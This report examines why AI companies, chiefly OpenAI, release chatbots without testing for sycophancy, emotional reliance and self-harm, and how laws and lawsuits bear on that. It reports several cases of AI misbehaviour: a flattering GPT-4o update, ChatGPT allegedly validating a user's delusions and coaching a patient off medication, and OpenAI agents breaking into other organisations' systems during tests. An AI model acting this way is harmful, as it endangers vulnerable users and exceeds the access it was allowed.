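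A hypothetical example shows why a target like this is risky. Suppose 1,000 people each use a chatbot three days a week, and a warmer version leads 20 of them to use it every day while the other 980 don't change their habits. The weekly total rises from 3,000 days of use to 3,080, so average daily use rises by 2.7%, more than half of a 5% target. A developer looking only at the total couldn't tell whether many people had found the chatbot slightly more useful or a few had become dependent on it.

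The memo is the most direct evidence connecting commercial pressure to emotional conversations, because in it the head of the product told staff that the safer chatbot was failing to win people over. About a month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, even though it scored worse on emotional reliance. The timing suggests a link, but nothing published shows that the memo influenced the decision, and work on the model must have been well advanced when the memo was sent.

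OpenAI hasn't always given users the chatbot they like best. It brought GPT-4o back after users protested in 2025, but then decided to retire it on February 13, 2026, although many of its remaining fans found GPT-5.2 cold. Fortune (2026) put their number at about 100,000, or 0.1% of daily users, so ignoring them costs the company little money. But in October 2026, OpenAI also made GPT-6 Luna less flattering, and everyone on its free plan uses that model.

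### Who pays for a delay?

Suppose running a new test would delay a launch by two weeks and cost the company $10 million in lost business. The test has a 10% chance of finding a fault that the company could then fix. The delay is worthwhile if the fault would do more than $100 million of harm, leaving aside what users lose by waiting.

If the company would eventually bear only 5% of that harm, through lawsuits or lost customers, the delay pays off for the company only if the harm would exceed $2 billion. If the harm would be between $100 million and $2 billion, a company that considered only its own costs would launch, even though waiting would be better overall.

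No company has published a calculation like this, and staff who care about users won't reason this way, but the example fits one pattern in OpenAI's decisions. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Those organisations could quickly see what had happened and whom to blame. It is much harder to prove that a chatbot caused someone to become isolated over six months, so the company is less likely to pay. OpenAI may also have had other reasons to treat the cases differently.

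### Explanations other than money

A/B tests reveal little about dangerous conversations, largely because such conversations are rare. Rarity doesn't explain the lack of a test before release, when a developer can use invented or simulated conversations. People at risk may also be more common than the visible crises. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking are among the most vulnerable to constant validation, and studies suggest they make up 5% to 15% of the population.

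Privacy is a better explanation for what outside researchers don't know. Altman has refused to give researchers the conversations of users who have died unless those users had consented. Laura Reiley, the mother of Sophie Rottenberg, wants researchers to have access. She called the privacy argument "a little rich" from an industry that relies on personal information, according to Complex's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. People may confide in a chatbot because they expect nobody else to read what they write, but without real conversations, outsiders can't find out how often chatbots fail people in danger or how realistic the simulated users are.

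Privacy was less of an obstacle inside OpenAI. In early 2025, its investigators were already looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but they weren't searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The company started doing that a few months later. Privacy law and users' expectations hadn't changed much in between, so the earlier omission looks more like a matter of priorities.

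Altman has also argued that "experts also aren't sure what to do" about suicidal users. The evidence partly supports him, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI often disagreed. This helps explain why developers have no agreed pass mark and why Anthropic hasn't published a score for ambiguous prompts. But clinicians agree more on narrow questions, so their disagreements don't justify avoiding testing altogether. Reiley replied to Altman that researchers have at least been clear that they need data.

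People also began using ChatGPT in ways OpenAI hadn't designed it for. It launched in late 2022 as a demonstration of an AI assistant, and a company can't test every use of a new invention in advance. This excuses much of the gap in testing during the first year or so. It is a much weaker excuse for 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week and OpenAI had already written about some of them becoming attached to it.

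Too much caution can turn away people who need help, so a careful company might take longer to write a rule and accept some bad replies rather than block a whole subject. But a model can become safer and more helpful at the same time. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford University whose lab compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and also gave more specific advice, while GPT-4o tended to recommend a crisis hotline.

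### Had the company named the risk before it shipped?

One way to separate these explanations is to check whether OpenAI knew about a risk before it released a model without testing for that risk. If it did, the company can't blame unforeseen uses, though it may still have found the test hard to build.

| Gap | Earlier warning | A release without the test | Test introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | OpenAI's published rules already forbade it | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | After that update |
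| Emotional reliance | OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, August 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | October 2025 |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | Strange emails from users to Altman, March 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | October 2025 |
| Eating disorders in adults | A researcher's tests, 2020 | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | No separate score found |
| Danger shown only through hints | None found before 2026 | Unclear | Results published in September 2026 |

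The oldest warning, about eating disorders, dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI was supplying its language model to the companion app Replika. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued about whether Replika should be allowed to use the model, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger later told the New York Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

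None of the innocent explanations works well for sycophancy. Flattery wasn't rare in the April 2025 update, and ordinary users noticed it within a weekend, without private conversations or a panel of psychiatrists. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own and could have waited until it was ready. Pressure to release the update is the most likely reason it didn't, although the staff involved may have underestimated the problem. Even the rollback was a compromise. OpenAI returned to its March version, which Altman also considered too sycophantic, because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in science, mathematics and coding.

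Emotional reliance is a more mixed case. OpenAI launched GPT-5 about a year after its warning. It spent roughly the first seven months on research it needed, because it had never studied its users' attachment before, and published the results about five months before the launch. It worked on the problem during those five months, and in June Heidecke told staff what his team was doing for vulnerable users. But it released GPT-5 two months before the test was ready, and there is no public evidence that it considered waiting.

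For psychosis and mania, OpenAI had about five months' notice. Recruiting clinicians and agreeing on a written guide takes time, so difficulty probably explains more of this delay. But the company could have used a rough test in the meantime. GPT-5 did so badly on the finished test that even a rough one might have detected the weakness.

Most of the remaining gap in tests of long-term harm comes from an unsolved scientific problem. No company knows how to predict before release whether a chatbot will leave someone more isolated after six months. A company with no rivals would have the same difficulty, though it could wait longer for the answer.

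Senior staff at Meta approved the company's rules for chatbot conversations with children, so the company hadn't overlooked the subject. Nothing published about the rules shows whether staff approved them to make the chatbots more popular.

Commercial pressure also can't explain why rival companies have different gaps. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had a sycophancy test years earlier, yet it has published no score for emotional reliance, which OpenAI now reports regularly. Competition limits how much time a company has for new tests, but which tests it builds first seems to depend more on its researchers' interests and on what has already gone wrong in public. OpenAI's work on sycophancy sped up after the April 2025 update embarrassed the company. Its tests for psychosis and emotional reliance appeared two months after the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by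 suicide, sued the company for wrongful death.

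## What do laws and lawsuits demand of testing before release?

The companion-chatbot laws of California and New York require companies to have a plan for users in crisis, but not to show that the plan works or to test how the chatbot handles a conversation about suicide. California's law on frontier models (the most powerful ones) and the European Union's AI Act do require developers to assess some risks before release, but mainly risks of large-scale harm.

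Lawsuits come too late to make a company test a model before launch, but they can cost it a lot of money if it skipped a test or its managers ignored a bad result.

### Four laws compared

The penalties in the table are for breaking the law. None of these laws sets a minimum score that a chatbot has to reach.

| Law | Is a test required before release? | Which harms? | Who sees the results? | Penalty |
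|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | No, only a crisis protocol | Suicide and self-harm, plus sexual content for minors | No test results. The public sees the protocol, and the state gets yearly referral counts from July 2027 | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California SB 53 (frontier models) | Yes in effect, under a framework the developer writes itself | Catastrophes | The public sees a summary at launch | Up to $1 million per violation |
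| New York's companion law | No, only a crisis protocol | Suicide and self-harm | No test results | Up to $15,000 a day |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Yes | "Systemic" risks, such as large-scale manipulation | Mainly the EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. That definition probably includes ChatGPT, although the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators may not let companion chatbots talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish its details.

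The law doesn't specify how often the protocol has to succeed. A company could publish a sensible protocol for a chatbot that recognises explicit statements but misses most hints, and readers couldn't tell from the protocol.

The yearly reports won't help much either. Suppose two chatbots each talk to 10,000 people with suicidal thoughts, and one refers 9,000 of them to a crisis line while the other refers 3,000. The operator of the worse chatbot will report a third as many referrals, which could look as if fewer of its users were in danger. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't define them or make operators report how many cases they miss.

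According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill required regular third-party audits and a published summary of the findings. Legislators later replaced the audits with self-reporting and exempted some products. The bill lost some supporters over these changes, according to a California Legislature analysis. The audits wouldn't necessarily have happened before each release, but an auditor could have checked whether the protocols worked.

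Since November 2025, New York's law has required operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address users' suicidal thoughts, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. It doesn't require operators to publish their protocols.

SB 53 is stricter about assessing risk but covers very different harms. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have helped create a weapon of mass destruction, committed something like a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. SB 53 would almost certainly not apply to a chatbot that made a hundred separate suicidal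 crises worse.

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty to test. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (red teaming), and reduce the risks they find. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way of showing compliance, must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under the code, developers should release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

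The code's definition of "harmful manipulation" concerns strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. It doesn't clearly cover emotional reliance, such as when a chatbot gradually isolates a lonely person. Regulators could argue for going further, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public health that can spread at scale. A faulty update that worsened delusions in even a small share of a billion users might qualify. The Act also bans AI systems that cause significant harm through manipulative techniques or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, but the ban doesn't specify which conversations a developer should test.

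### What the FTC asked

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. Among other things, the FTC asked how the companies measure, test for and monitor negative effects before and after release, especially on children and teenagers. A California State Senate press release supporting SB 243 mentioned the inquiry.

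The FTC can use orders like these to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders require companies to describe their tests, but not to run new ones. The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings from the inquiry, including whether companies with no published test results have private ones.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. MLex's *OpenAI* lists their claims as defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and unfair competition. Seven more suits followed in November. According to the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which helped bring them, four concern people who died by suicide, and survivors brought the other three.

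In February 2026, a California court ordered the coordination of twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) covers all seven of the November suits. By December 1, the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination keeps several judges from deciding the same questions separately, but it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT caused any of the harm. None of the cases, including Raine, seems to have reached a verdict by early December.

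In a related case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court over his death, and his mother's estate is suing in state court over hers. OpenAI argued that the state case should displace the federal one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that Chief Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument in April, a ruling that only lets both cases continue. He reasoned that encouraging harm to others and encouraging self-harm were not necessarily the same issue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

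In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over safety risks. Its complaint accuses the company of deceiving parents about ChatGPT's safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘People are getting hurt’*. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that these suits accuse OpenAI of rushing out one model after another without enough safety testing. The eight states share the same lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, so the suits are not independent evidence. Texas sued later in October under its own law against deceptive trade practices, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

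The eight states want financial penalties and an end to allegedly misleading safety claims, and some want OpenAI to delete data about minors, Mint reports. Arkansas also wants to restrict the testing of advanced AI and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI adds safeguards, according to Katz (2026), in *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. It wants to limit testing because OpenAI's agents have attacked other organisations' systems during tests.

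The demand closest to a release test comes from the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. They want children's access to ChatGPT restricted until an independent party verifies that it is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If a court agreed, it would have to decide what counts as safe, because no published pass mark currently defines it.

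### Is ChatGPT a product?

Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. It generally doesn't apply to services, so customers who sue over a service usually have to prove carelessness or rely on another law. In the coordinated cases, OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service". National Law Review expects that description to be decisive if a court accepts it, but it would decide only the product liability claims. The families also allege negligence, and the states rely mainly on consumer protection law.

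The most relevant earlier case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought against Character.AI after her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let the claims about defective design and failure to warn proceed. According to National Law Review, the ruling treated the chatbot as a product where the claims concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes whether a chatbot is a product as still an open question. The case settled before the court could test the claims against evidence, so it is weak support for either side in the OpenAI cases.

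Social media cases give plaintiffs some encouragement. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user, and in June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that the judge separated the harm done by design features from any harm done by content. The distinction mattered because Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from many claims over what other people post. Meta expects to win on appeal.

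This line is harder to draw for a chatbot because ChatGPT's design affects people mainly through the words it produces, whereas Instagram's endless feed would work the same way whatever the posts contained. But OpenAI's own model writes those words, so OpenAI has a weaker claim to protection under a law about other people's posts.

### How tests become evidence

To prove defective design, plaintiffs usually try to show that a safer version was feasible, and comparisons between models can help. The clinicians who worked with OpenAI found 52% fewer undesired replies about self-harm from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, and lawyers could present this as proof that GPT-4o could have been safer. OpenAI could answer that it didn't know how to make those improvements when it released GPT-4o in 2024.

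In California, whether a chatbot is a product or a service may also affect what evidence a jury hears. Plaintiffs there usually can't use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because that might discourage companies from making repairs. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability. If ChatGPT is a product, a jury might therefore hear about later improvements that it wouldn't hear about in a case based only on negligence.

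Plaintiffs can also use a company's written rules as evidence. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT helped her come off her medication before she died in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that their complaint compares two parts of OpenAI's Model Spec. Users can't override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on regulated medical advice has lower authority. The family argues that OpenAI knew how to create a firmer safeguard and chose not to.

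The comparison shows that OpenAI could have written a stricter rule, but not that the model would have followed it in a conversation lasting weeks. A test would be better evidence of whether it would. An absolute rule might also stop the chatbot from explaining a prescription to someone who had misunderstood it, and OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask the chatbot about health.

A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew or could have known. Plaintiffs could use OpenAI's August 2024 system card to show that it knew about emotional reliance, but OpenAI could answer that the card also told the public. Plaintiffs would reply that ordinary users don't read system cards, and that a warning is useful only if it reaches the person at risk.

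The states' deception claims involve comparing what OpenAI told consumers with what it knew. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable users to serious risks. Lawyers for a state might point to OpenAI's August 2025 claim of "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy reliance. GPT-5's poor score on the later reliance test wouldn't prove that claim deceptive, because OpenAI didn't have the test when it made the claim. Internal results from before the launch would be much stronger evidence.

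In a negligence case, a company's failure to run a test can be evidence against it. Plaintiffs have to show that a reasonably careful company would have run the test and found the problem. This is why so many complaints mention rushed testing, including the disputed week of testing before GPT-4o's launch. OpenAI spent that week testing for catastrophic risks, so the episode only weakly supports a claim about emotional conversations.

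None of these test results alone can show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. If a model handles 23% of difficult self-harm conversations badly, a jury still has to decide what happened in one conversation and whether the person would have lived without that conversation, so the chat log will usually matter more than the score. Deception claims largely avoid this problem because a state can often win penalties for misleading statements without proving that they led to a death.

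### OpenAI's answers

In its November 2025 answer to the Raine complaint, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death, blamed it at least partly on his misuse of ChatGPT, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that number is right, the crisis response often worked, but other replies may still have been unsafe, especially late in a long conversation.

OpenAI has made different arguments about the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, over which victims and their families are suing it in federal court. In September 2026 it said that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Curley's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (2026). In October it added that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable for a criminal's use of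 factual information, as Field reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and by late November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too, according to Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026).

The argument about factual information is stronger in a case about a shooting than in one about a delusion. A gunman might have found the same facts with a search engine, but Soelberg's family alleges that ChatGPT agreed with him that his mother was spying on him, which a search engine wouldn't have done.

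In response to the eight states, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving protections such as parental controls and break reminders. He called Wan's death heartbreaking and said OpenAI had since discontinued the model she used, GPT-4o. Retiring the model protects future users but has little bearing on whether OpenAI tested it properly before release.

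### Does liability encourage testing?

A company facing lawsuits has a reason to find faults before its users do, but also a reason to avoid writing them down. In a lawsuit, it may have to hand over internal test results and emails, and a record showing that managers knew about a danger could increase the damages. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that courts have sometimes awarded punitive damages in product liability cases. In California, plaintiffs can get them by proving that a company consciously disregarded people's safety.

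An invented example shows how these incentives can conflict. A new model has a 20% chance of containing a serious fault, and a $2 million test would reveal it. If the company launches a faulty model without testing, lawsuits cost it $50 million. If it finds the fault and launches anyway, the lawsuits cost it $150 million. A fix removes the fault completely.

| What the company does | Expected cost if a fix costs $20 million | Expected cost if a fix costs $60 million |
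|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | $10 million | $10 million |
| Tests and fixes any fault | $6 million | $14 million |
| Tests and launches anyway | $32 million | $32 million |

The company saves money by testing if the fix costs less than $40 million. If the fix costs more, not testing is the cheapest option, because the company would rather not know about a fault it doesn't want to repair.

Courts can change this by treating a missing test as carelessness. If the cost of launching an untested faulty model rose from $50 million to $100 million, the expected cost of not testing would be $20 million, and the company would do better to test and fix in both cases. If courts accept the argument, the complaints about insufficient testing could matter even to companies that aren't being sued.

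Liability also gives companies more reason to test for some harms than for others. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a gambling case from December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed claims about addiction because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. Under that rule, someone who lost friendships because of a chatbot but was never physically hurt would have no product liability claim. Reducing emotional reliance may also cost companies money, because people tend to like the warmth that contributes to it. A company that thought only about lawsuits would probably test carefully for suicide and self-harm and much less for dependence.

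Lawsuits don't appear to have stopped OpenAI from publishing bad results so far. It added new tests after the Raines sued, and in August 2026 it published GPT-5.6 Sol's decline on self-harm while many of the California cases were pending. The lawsuits may have encouraged this, though OpenAI was also under pressure from the press and regulators. But published results can't show whether staff avoided running a test or left a worry out of an email, and a company that publishes almost nothing gives plaintiffs less evidence to use before they sue. A law requiring tests and public results would remove that advantage, but SB 243 no longer contains even the audits its sponsors first proposed.
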